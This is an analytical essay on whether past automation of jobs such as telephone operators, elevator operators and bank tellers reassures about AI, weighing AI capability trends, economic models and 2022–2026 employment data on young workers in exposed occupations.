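AT&T lost up to 40 percent of its operators each year. At that rate, it could in theory have halved its staff in under a year and a half by not replacing those who left. But it needed a fully staffed switchboard until the day it changed to automatic switching, and the changeover took a few minutes. Banks could shrink their teller workforce more gently because they closed branches over many years.

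### Women who came later

Young women who reached working age after the switch did better. This table gives the change in each occupation's share of working women, in percentage points.

| | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |

Growth in restaurant and secretarial work made up for most of the lost telephone operator jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross's research summary *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (2021) reports that working women aged 19 to 22 ended up in similar-paying jobs, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to be in lower-paying ones.

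Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that the switch did not reduce the employment of later cohorts, but their estimate is imprecise. The share of young women in work rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, while the loss of operator jobs was only 0.66 points. On its own, the employment rate is therefore consistent with none of the lost jobs being replaced. The growth of particular occupations is better evidence that young women found other work.

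That growth did not come from cheaper calls. AT&T usually raised its rates when it introduced dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that young women had pushed other groups out of these jobs, or that electricity and motor vehicles were spreading at the same time as dial telephones. They found no fall in wages, though their data could have missed a change of up to 10 percent.

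They favour the explanation that employers found new uses for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had never employed a secretary before. A doctor, for example, might have wanted a stenographer but been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff. The case rests partly on ruling out other explanations. Restaurant work grew more than secretarial work but didn't spread to new industries in the same way.

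New jobs did not appear everywhere. In cities that the first years of the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch. Cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly hired men, also adjusted less well. Where later cohorts did well, they were moving into office work at a time when employers wanted many more office workers.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the difference between the two groups to their investment in the occupation. Older operators had spent years learning skills that few other employers needed, while girls still at school could prepare for other work.

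### Elevator operators

Elevator operators are the only occupation in Bessen's count of the 1950 census that automation eliminated, but machines took over the job in stages. According to The Health Care Blog, elevators got buttons in 1892, electronic signal control in 1924 and automatic doors in 1948, and the first one without an operator was in a Dallas office building in 1950. While each elevator still needed an operator, the Census Bureau's count of operators rose with the number of elevators, from 25,000 in 1910 to 68,000 in 1930 and 97,000 in 1950.

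The number of elevator operators fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970, 62 percent below its 1950 level. New buildings no longer created jobs for operators. Some operators had become something like concierges who helped passengers find the right floor, but most building owners evidently wouldn't pay a full wage for that.

Passengers' distrust probably delayed the adoption of automatic elevators. Fox News dates them to 1900 and says Americans took another five decades to become comfortable with them. Gizmodo quotes an account of people who walked into a driverless elevator and straight back out to look for the operator. It identifies the turning point as a 1945 strike by New York operators that kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs. The strike gave owners a reason to want elevators without operators, but the equipment also had to be ready, and Elevator World's *1950s Innovations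 in Elevator Cab Design* dates the modern operatorless elevator to the early 1950s.

### Photographic process workers

Photographic process workers developed film and made prints. BLS expected digital cameras to reduce their numbers and adjusted its usual method to account for this. It projected that employment in the occupation would fall 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014.

| | Photographic process workers |
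|---|---|
| 2004 | 86,300 |
| 2014, as BLS had projected | about 65,900 |
| 2014, actual | 28,800 |
| 2023 | 9,200 |

The actual fall by 2014 was 67 percent. The decline then sped up, from an average of about 10 percent a year in the first decade to 12 percent a year from 2014 to 2023.

BLS staff point out in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* that they predicted the decline before it appeared in employment data. But this was about as easy as such forecasts get, because digital cameras already worked and customers were already buying them. Even so, BLS projected only about a third of the job loss. Its method may be too cautious even when BLS foresees a technology's effects.

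### Travel agents

Travel agents lost their work when customers began booking online. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) reports that the United States had almost 270,000 travel agents in 1990 and that more than four in five of those jobs had since disappeared. It is an opinion piece, so its figures are rougher than a BLS series. The decline is steeper than the 60 percent drop in travel agency employment since the dot-com peak, but that figure covers the whole industry and starts from a different year.

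The same piece contrasted travel agents with bank tellers. It put the number of tellers at 472,000 in 2018 and said they would probably survive, since they had already lasted so long alongside ATMs and mobile banking. In fact, their number was already falling. The numbers justified the contrast in 2019, but the customers who had stopped visiting travel agents were also ceasing to visit bank branches.

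### How these jobs differed from the survivors

| Occupation | Work that machines took over | Effect of extra demand | Other tasks | Customers' use of the old service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local telephone operators | Nearly all | Extra local calls needed no operator | Long-distance calls and enquiries, for fewer people | Ended with the switch |
| Elevator operators after 1950 | All the essential work | New elevators needed no operator | Helping passengers | Faded away |
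| Photographic process workers | Little, but digital cameras made it unnecessary | Extra photographs needed no film | Few | Collapsed |
| Travel agents | Searching and booking | Customers booked extra trips themselves | Planning expensive trips | Fell sharply |
| Bank tellers before 2010 | Handling cash | New branches needed tellers | Selling and customer service | Continued |
| Radiologists | Little so far | Extra scans need a radiologist | Advising doctors, supervising scans | Continues |

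Occupations lasted while each extra sale still needed the worker, which was true of elevator operators until about 1950 and bank tellers until about 2010. Growing demand for the product doesn't distinguish the occupations that disappeared from those that survived. Americans made more telephone calls and rode more elevators as telephone and elevator operators lost work, so a forecaster who saw growing demand could easily have expected those jobs to last.

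The last column of the table separates these cases, but it would not work for every occupation. Businesses still needed someone to keep their accounts after they bought accounting software, yet the number of accounting clerks fell by about a third. Hand-loom weavers lost their livelihoods while cloth sales were growing rapidly. An occupation can decline even if customers want the same things as before, when employers find a cheaper way to provide them.

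Every declining occupation kept some workers for other tasks, but never enough to preserve its size. In the telephone industry, long-distance and enquiry work went mostly to older, more experienced operators. Women aged 16 to 25 made up about two-thirds of the industry's operators in 1920 and just over a quarter in 1940.

### Automation and obsolescence

Bessen does not count job losses as automation when technology makes a product obsolete, as happened with the telegraph. The number of telegraph operators fell from 75,000 in 1920 to 13,000 in 1970. The decline of photographic process workers wouldn't count either, since digital cameras removed the need for film rather than making it cheaper to develop.

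He also treats self-service separately, arguing that an airline ticket kiosk moves work from the ticket agent to the traveller without necessarily reducing it. He therefore sees no particular reason to expect such changes to cause major job losses overall. But travellers aren't paid to book their own flights, so moving the work to them can reduce paid employment even if the total hours of work stay the same.

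The categories overlap. A travel website does some of the agent's work and leaves the rest to the customer. Likewise, with a dial telephone, the exchange makes the connection but the caller has to dial. Work can also move to another occupation. Desktop publishing software let graphic designers lay out pages themselves, so the number of typesetters fell while the number of designers rose. A typesetter could lose a job this way even if publishing employed as many people as before.

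Whether automation or obsolescence eliminated a job makes little difference to a worker who has already lost it. Feigenbaum and Gross's results suggest that age, experience and local demand for other workers mattered much more. The distinction is more useful for predicting job losses. Partial automation can leave useful tasks with the same employer, as it did for bank tellers when cash machines spread, while obsolescence can close the whole workplace, as when a photo lab's customers stop using film.

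Obsolescence is also harder to predict from a list of tasks. An exposure score for photographic process workers in 2000 would have measured whether machines could load film, mix chemicals and inspect prints. Digital cameras did none of those things, so the workers could have scored low shortly before most of their jobs disappeared.

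## Which features of current AI weaken or support the old reassurance

Occupations survived past automation for particular reasons, so their record is only as comforting as those reasons are durable. Schickling, for example, calls fears of widespread job loss from AI "likely overblown", and his argument from the history of bank tellers takes several things for granted about what AI will do. Spelled out, historical reassurance rests on five premises:

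1. Automation will be partial, so people will still do some of the tasks in each job.
2. Demand will grow as prices fall, by enough to make up for the labour saved.
3. Workers will have other useful tasks to spend their freed time on.
4. New tasks will appear, and employers will give them to people.
5. Adoption will be slow enough for workers to adjust.

If automation is complete, extra sales create no jobs and no other tasks remain, so the second and third premises fail along with the first. If it is partial, growing demand, remaining tasks or new tasks may each be enough to sustain an occupation. The pace of adoption mostly affects who bears the losses. When adoption is slow, employers can reduce staff by not replacing people who leave, as banks did. When it is sudden, they have to lay people off, as AT&T did.

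### The limits Bessen set

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, is more cautious than many people who quote him. He concluded that technical change will create jobs in an industry "if demand is sufficiently elastic and AI does not completely replace humans". He also restricted the analysis to the next 10 or 20 years, a period that ends between 2028 and 2038.

He gave two reasons for stopping there. Markets may become saturated, and AI may become able to replace many more occupations completely, in which case demand would no longer affect employment in them. Saturation could come early if AI quickly cuts the cost of financial or health services. Customers would satisfy their wants sooner, and those industries could go from adding jobs to losing them within a few years, a shift that took the American cotton industry more than a century.

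Bessen expected automation to remain partial because the AI of 2018 did some tasks well but failed "miserably" at others that people do. He thought some drivers and warehouse workers might be exceptions. His description of AI was fair in 2018 but needs to be checked again for 2026.

### How much of a job AI covers

Schickling is optimistic except about occupations built around a very narrow set of activities, such as switchboard operators. But whether a job counts as narrow depends on how much of it the machine can do. A program that can read invoices, record them, write to the supplier and draft the monthly report can do much more of a bookkeeper's job than a calculator can.

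Breadth therefore weakens the first premise, but the evidence for breadth consists mostly of exposure scores. Actual use was still limited. According to Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, people used AI to help with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. Most forecasters had expected 4 percent.

A machine that does most of a job still leaves the worker in place if it can't do the rest. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that one line of a job description can include many tasks. A model that writes excellent slides does only one part of teaching economic theory, because the lecturer also has to plan the course, recall the theories, answer questions, set and grade problems, and notice from students' faces that they are lost.

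The best-documented example of AI agents in a workplace comes from OpenAI, whose researchers build the agents and know how to use them. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

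OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and 79 percent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. They failed at about 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Such uneven results within a single line of work are typical of partial automation. OpenAI has strong reasons to automate the whole job and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

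A firm might also eliminate a job without automating its tasks one by one, as Oks thinks happened to bank tellers when customers switched to banking on their phones. He thinks companies are still fitting AI into jobs designed for people, and he expects little displacement while they do. He sees a bigger threat in firms organised from the start to run without people. Managers had to redesign work around earlier technologies, but AI might eventually do the redesigning itself. Oks gives no example of such a firm, so his argument is a reason to expect a break from the past but not yet evidence of one.

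### The tasks workers would move to

Bank tellers could move to selling, and paralegals to drafting, because the machines of the time did neither. A language model can do many of the tasks next to the one it takes over. This weakens the third premise most in office work, where those tasks also consist of reading, writing and talking to customers.

The same problem affects new tasks. Korinek and Suh argue that a new task is usually a new combination of old ones. Their example is prompt engineering, which involves deciding what you want, writing a request, reading and judging the result, and trying again, all things people did before language models existed. If that is right, a machine that can do the components can often do the new task as soon as it appears. Checking the training runs of large models is a fairly new kind of work, and OpenAI's agents already complete most of these checks.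 But the argument is theoretical, and much of the new work that Autor and colleagues found in census records had nothing to do with machines.

People keep a clearer advantage on tasks where the answer is hard to check. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for each success. This requires a quick and reliable test of success, which is available for code but not for a choice of research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

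These results support the third premise, but they cover only a few specialised tasks. METR also finds that models are improving at work that is hard to score. And even if people remain better at judgement, most jobs don't require enough of it to fill a working day.

### Speed

METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

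At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Someone who began a five-year medical residency today would finish about 17 doublings later, and no one can sensibly extrapolate that far. Workers and students used to be able to plan around what a machine could do, and that is now much harder.

The pace of growth seems solid on these tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR estimates the time people need for each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons are less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62.

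Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Early progress was less impressive than the chart suggests, but today's models are well beyond 30 minutes.

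The more serious doubt is whether benchmarks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google on tasks that employees gave to AI. The measure is the task length at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. Naam's ratios imply a length of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, against 26.7 hours in an estimate extrapolated from benchmarks. He points out that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer.

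The ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google exaggerate the gap because they start from an extrapolation. According to Todd, METR's 80 percent figure had reached three hours by April 2026, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. As Naam discusses, some of the remaining gap could come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled. But even a tenfold gap would mean that an employer who needs the work to be right four times in five can leave AI alone for minutes rather than days.

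### Software with no machine to install

The pace of earlier automation depended on how fast companies could install equipment. AT&T did not finish replacing its switchboards until 1978, and Oks reports that the United States went from 31 cash machines per million people in 1975 to 1,135 in 2000. By contrast, a company can give its whole staff a new AI model the day it is released, through programs they already use.

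Chicago Booth Review cites research that found people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Todd notes that superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July. This rapid adoption weakens the fifth premise, although a firm can buy a lot of AI without employing fewer people.

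AI still needs machinery. It runs on chips in someone else's building, and the customer pays to use them. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Few employers would pay that much to replace a worker. Cheaper chips and models would remove this obstacle, but until then the cost of heavy use will slow adoption outside the richest firms.

### Wrong answers and legal responsibility

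Models still make mistakes that someone has to catch. In Hong's comparison of models that write radiology reports, the share of output with hallucinations ranged from 5 to 55 percent.

An employer that can't tolerate such errors needs someone who knows the subject to check the output, so unreliability supports the first premise. But a career that depends on unreliability is insecure, because error rates differ so much between models. If one developer can get the rate down to 5 percent, others probably can too.

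Legal responsibility is a more durable protection because it doesn't depend on how accurate AI is. Rules like Medicare's requirement that a physician read each scan keep automation partial and slow adoption, and the evidence for this effect in radiology is strong. Outside medicine and auditing, there is little evidence of how many jobs the law protects. Legislators can also change the rules. In Schickling's example, Congress gave electronic signatures legal force ten years before banks emptied their branches.

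A rule that requires a person to sign off on the work doesn't fix how many people are needed to do it. If better software let a radiologist responsibly sign a report in a fifth of the time, a hospital could obey the law with far fewer radiologists per scan. The time that a careful review takes and the growth in the number of scans protect the occupation.

### Bodies, unwritten knowledge and unmet demand

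Language models can't lift a patient or repair a pipe. Korinek and Suh cite the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that people find some tasks, such as seeing, easy only because a large part of the brain works on them, and that machines need a great deal of computation to do the same. Arithmetic, which people find hard, takes a computer very little computation. Up to 2018, the mostly physical occupations in Handel's list grew faster than total employment, which is consistent with physical work being hard to automate.

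This supports the first premise for nurses, plumbers and cleaners, and it means office workers have other jobs they could move into. Those jobs may not pay well, because if many people moved into physical and care work at once, they would compete with one another for it, as newcomers to hand-loom weaving did. Self-driving trucks on Texas highways also show that machines are slowly getting better at physical work.

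Workers also know things that nobody has written down, such as which customer exaggerates or why the last attempt at a merger failed, and a model can't learn these from text. METR's staff may have found the AI-designed evaluations useless partly because the models couldn't know what the staff had already tried or needed next. Evidence on the value of such knowledge comes mainly from case studies, like that of the customer service company in Hangzhou. This knowledge may also protect existing workers better than newcomers, who haven't acquired it yet.

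Unmet demand supports the second premise. Bessen expects demand to respond strongly where a technology meets large needs that people can't yet afford to satisfy. Legal advice and medical care are plausible examples, and Chicago Booth Review mentions hospitals and imaging centres with backlogs of more than a month. Such demand has to exceed the 1/*s* threshold to preserve jobs, and the estimates of how far it does are guesses by a language model. It helps workers only if serving each additional customer still requires a worker.

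| Feature of AI in late 2026 | Premise affected | Effect on the premise | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth across office tasks | Partial automation | Weakens | Good for capability, weak for jobs |
| Agents that replace a whole process | Partial automation | Weakens | Thin, with no clear example yet |
| Reach into neighbouring tasks | Other tasks, new tasks | Weakens | Fair for drafting and checking, theoretical for the rest |
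| Fast improvement | Time to adjust | Weakens | Strong on tests, disputed for real work |
| Delivery as software | Time to adjust | Weakens | Strong for take-up, weak for jobs |
| Wrong answers | Partial automation | Supports for now | Fair, but models differ widely |
| Legal responsibility | Partial automation, time to adjust | Supports | Strong in radiology, thin elsewhere |
| Physical and in-person work | Partial automation | Supports | Good up to 2018 |
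| Judgement and unwritten knowledge | Other tasks | Supports | Small tests and case studies |
| Unmet demand | Growing demand | Supports | Rough estimates |

Current AI weakens the old reassurance mostly through what it can do and how quickly firms can get it. Support for the reassurance comes mostly from what surrounds the work, such as laws, customers and physical places. An office job that needs no licence, produces checkable results and is done entirely on a computer has few of these protections.

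### When AI can do every task

The best counterargument is that the last tasks left to people become more valuable because they are bottlenecks for everything else. Korinek and Suh test this idea in a model of a whole economy and find that bottlenecks protect pay only under certain conditions.

In their model, the economy combines many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. People can do all tasks. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* the amount of capital, meaning machines and equipment, per worker. Korinek and Suh measure how easily one task can replace another with a number that they set at one half. Output per worker is then

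**output = *A* / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²)**

where *A* is the general level of technology. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. As automation proceeds, the same number of people crowd into fewer human-only tasks. While Φ/(1 − Φ) is less than *K*, people are still scarce there and earn more than a machine would. Beyond that point some of them have to work alongside machines on automated tasks, and all wages fall to what a machine earns for the same work.

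Korinek and Suh start with Φ at 0.608, *K* at 4.6 and *A* at 0.5. Putting those values into the formula gives the wages below.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage if capital stays the same | Wage with four times the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.40 | 2.54 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 3.31 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 3.58 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 1.71 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With unchanged capital, wages fall to the floor of 0.50 when machines can do about 82 percent of tasks, although people are still needed for the other 18 percent. With four times the capital, wages first rise well above their starting level, because the additional machines have to be combined with human work. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. In both columns, wages fall to the floor once machines can do everything.

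Their simulations track both automation and the accumulation of capital. When machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow roughly in line with output indefinitely. When machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. When it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, AI automates a large group of tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again. A worker who was 55 at the start would be about 64 by then, so the recovery would be little help to them, even if it reassured economists.

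The disagreement between optimists and pessimists is partly about whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh point out that the brain's computing capacity is finite, which suggests they do. Society could still reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. The model's numerical results depend on parameters that Korinek and Suh chose for illustration, and its basic version has only one kind of worker. Everyone in it also keeps working, so the harm takes the form of lower pay rather than job losses. Hand-loom weavers are the closest historical case, since their number rose until 1820 while their earnings fell by more than half.

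A second argument for the optimists is comparative advantage, which holds that it can be profitable to hire someone who is worse than a machine at everything, as long as the machine is more valuable doing other work. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour on a large group of chips can either draft 20 contracts or run an experiment worth $2,000. Each contract drafted by AI then costs $100 in lost research, so a person who drafts one an hour can charge up to $100 for it. If companies build so many chips that another experiment is worth only $200, the person can charge no more than $10.

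Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, read the work of the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo as a formal version of this argument. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. It separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottlenecks and may leave some supplementary work to people. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, Restrepo suggests that much of today's work may never be automated, and that computing power may go to the bottlenecks instead.

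That outcome keeps people employed, but it reverses the usual bottleneck argument because people are left with the work that matters least for growth. Their pay settles at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce their work. Each extra unit of computing power eventually adds the same output, so the economy keeps growing while pay levels off and workers' share of national income approaches zero. People could earn more or less than today, depending on how much computing power it takes to imitate them.

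Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise the rigour of Restrepo's definitions and describe his results as predictions about a world with abundant computing power. In 2026, with its $23,000 daily bills, computing power is not yet abundant. Comparative advantage protects workers best while computing power is scarce, so it is a stronger argument about the next few years than about the long run. Oks also relies on comparative advantage, and argues that whether AI displaces workers depends on whether people working with AI produce more than AI alone. But he can't see why a fully automated firm would need people, and he warns against taking comfort from the history of earlier technologies.

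### Forecasts of AI and forecasts of job loss

Forecasters have tended to expect too little of AI. In October 2026 Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had predicted that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

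Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, followed by AI experts. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months.

Cotra, who studies these trends for a living, describes making the same mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, her best estimate for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too low.

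Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared 2025 predictions for five benchmarks with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The median was far off only on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where it was about 20 points too low. Errors seem to grow when forecasters look several years ahead, as anyone choosing an occupation has to.

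Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have large effects on employment by now, and so far they have been right. He did not score predictions of job loss. The older record suggests that people who predicted the end of an occupation were often too pessimistic, as Hinton was about radiologists and Deloitte was about 450,000 bank workers. But official projections for shrinking occupations were often too optimistic, as they were for tellers and photographic process workers.

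AI has thus progressed faster than expected without the job losses many people predicted. An optimist can fairly conclude that replacing workers with capable machines is harder than it looks. A pessimist can reply that most of the surprising progress is less than two years old, which is too little time for firms to reorganise, and that people who underestimated the technology may now be underestimating its effects. Studies of exposed occupations since 2022 provide direct evidence on this question.

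Company leaders' good record of predicting AI benchmark scores is also weak evidence that they can predict job losses. Applying Todd's rule to Amodei's five-year forecast for entry-level office jobs would give 5 to 15 years, but the rule comes from predictions about what AI can do, which Amodei knows a great deal about. Whether an insurance company will hire fewer trainees depends on its managers, customers and regulators.

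## Jobs exposed to generative AI since 2022

In an interview published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, six points below the low end of that range, but the forecast period runs until May 2030.

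### Forecasts with a deadline

Amodei has changed his emphasis several times since then. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in a January 2026 essay, sounded more hopeful in May, and argued in June that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. None of the statements Lichtenberg reports gives a new deadline, so the 2025 forecast is still the one to evaluate.

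| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with unemployment at 10–20% | May 2030 at the latest | Open; unemployment 4.0% |
| Larry Fink, BlackRock | Unemployment among 2026 graduates could be the highest in years | 2026 | No sign of a rise by August |
| Peter McCrory, Anthropic | No noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI | July 2027 | Open |

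Anthropic's chief executive and its head of economics, McCrory, have made nearly opposite forecasts. In September 2026 the company described three levels of disruption to the US job market. Jassem (2026) puts the possible loss at one in five white-collar jobs in four years. No single outcome would refute these scenarios.

Statisticians can check Amodei's unemployment prediction every month, but no agency counts "entry-level white-collar jobs". The closest thing to a count is a study of young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

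### Young workers in payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP. They first published the study in August 2025, and the August 2026 version follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. They rank occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, divide them into fifths, and compare employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

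| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| All workers aged 22–25 | −2% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |
| All workers in the sample | about +6% |

The study's main estimate is that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Young workers' employment fell 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grew 10 percent in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), so a little under half of the gap comes from growth elsewhere rather than lost jobs.

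By the same measure the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by 4 points in 11 months. At that pace it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030, a very large loss for one age group but less than half. Amodei expects the pace to increase, which this extrapolation can't test.

Fewer young people are getting these jobs, but those who have them aren't losing them more often. The rate at which young workers left their employers fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others, so the employment gap comes from hiring. When telephone operators were automated, by contrast, the women already in the job suffered most, and later cohorts mostly found other work. It is unclear whether today's later cohorts will do as well. Growth in less exposed occupations has made up for most, but not all, of young workers' losses.

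Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Claude to do, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Young workers fared worse in occupations where people mostly hand over the task. For ages 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing over tasks, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Where people mostly ask for help, employment was flat or rising, especially among workers over 40. This is the best evidence in the study that AI has something to do with the gap, because few other explanations predict this pattern.

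### Other explanations for the gap

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms hire less when borrowing costs more. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued that higher rates don't explain why young workers in particular lost out. Their August revision supports this argument. In their preferred sample, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 points relative to the least exposed fifth, or 17.8 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. But the sensitivity measure comes from years before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss part of the effect on office work.

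Education matters much more. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates halves the gap, to about 9 points. In a second sample, of firms observed since 2021, it cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can barely distinguish these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

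The decline also began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others during the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 came after ChatGPT's release and took young workers below their position in 2018 and 2019.

Finally, firms that use ADP aren't typical. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. In professional, information and financial services the gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points. The sources differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's exposed jobs growing much faster than other jobs. Part of the difference comes from the Census Bureau's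 revised immigration estimates, which changed the survey's weights. The finding is therefore fairly solid for private office industries and doubtful for the economy as a whole.

### The same pattern after earlier recessions

Meng and Chen looked for the gap in public data in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026, latest version November). They relied mainly on the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau compiles from employers' records, and compared young workers with older ones, in exposed industries and in others. Their estimates up to the end of 2025, converted from logarithms, are below.

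| | Exposed industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24 | −13% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44 | +2% | +7% |

Employment in exposed industries fell relative to other industries by about 20 percent among young workers and about 5 percent among older workers. Adjusting for the decline among older workers leaves a gap of about 16 percent, close to the result from the payroll data, which is an independent source.

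Meng and Chen then made the same calculation for two recessions that came before chatbots. The gap was about 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the recession of 2008 and 2009. Young people in this kind of work apparently fare worse than older workers whenever employers become cautious, so the size of the gap alone is weak evidence of an effect from AI. In the earlier recessions, employment in exposed industries fell for both age groups, but this time it held up for older workers, which appears to be new.

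Their second source, the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, is less clear. It shows a gap of about 12 percent, with almost no fall in the number of young people in exposed jobs. Averaging the same survey differently shrinks the gap to 2 percent, which could easily be chance.

### New graduates

*Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper from September 2026, sorts graduates by how exposed their college major is. It reports that employment among the most exposed new graduates was initially 5 percentage points lower and their earnings were 13 percent lower, partly because they had moved into lower-paying sectors.

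Yet the jump in graduate unemployment that Fink feared didn't come. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the monthly household survey and found that recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 was no higher than in earlier summers. It also hadn't risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

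Both results can be right. A marketing graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, so the change appears in earnings data but not in the unemployment rate. A weak effect on the most exposed majors may also disappear in an average over all graduates.

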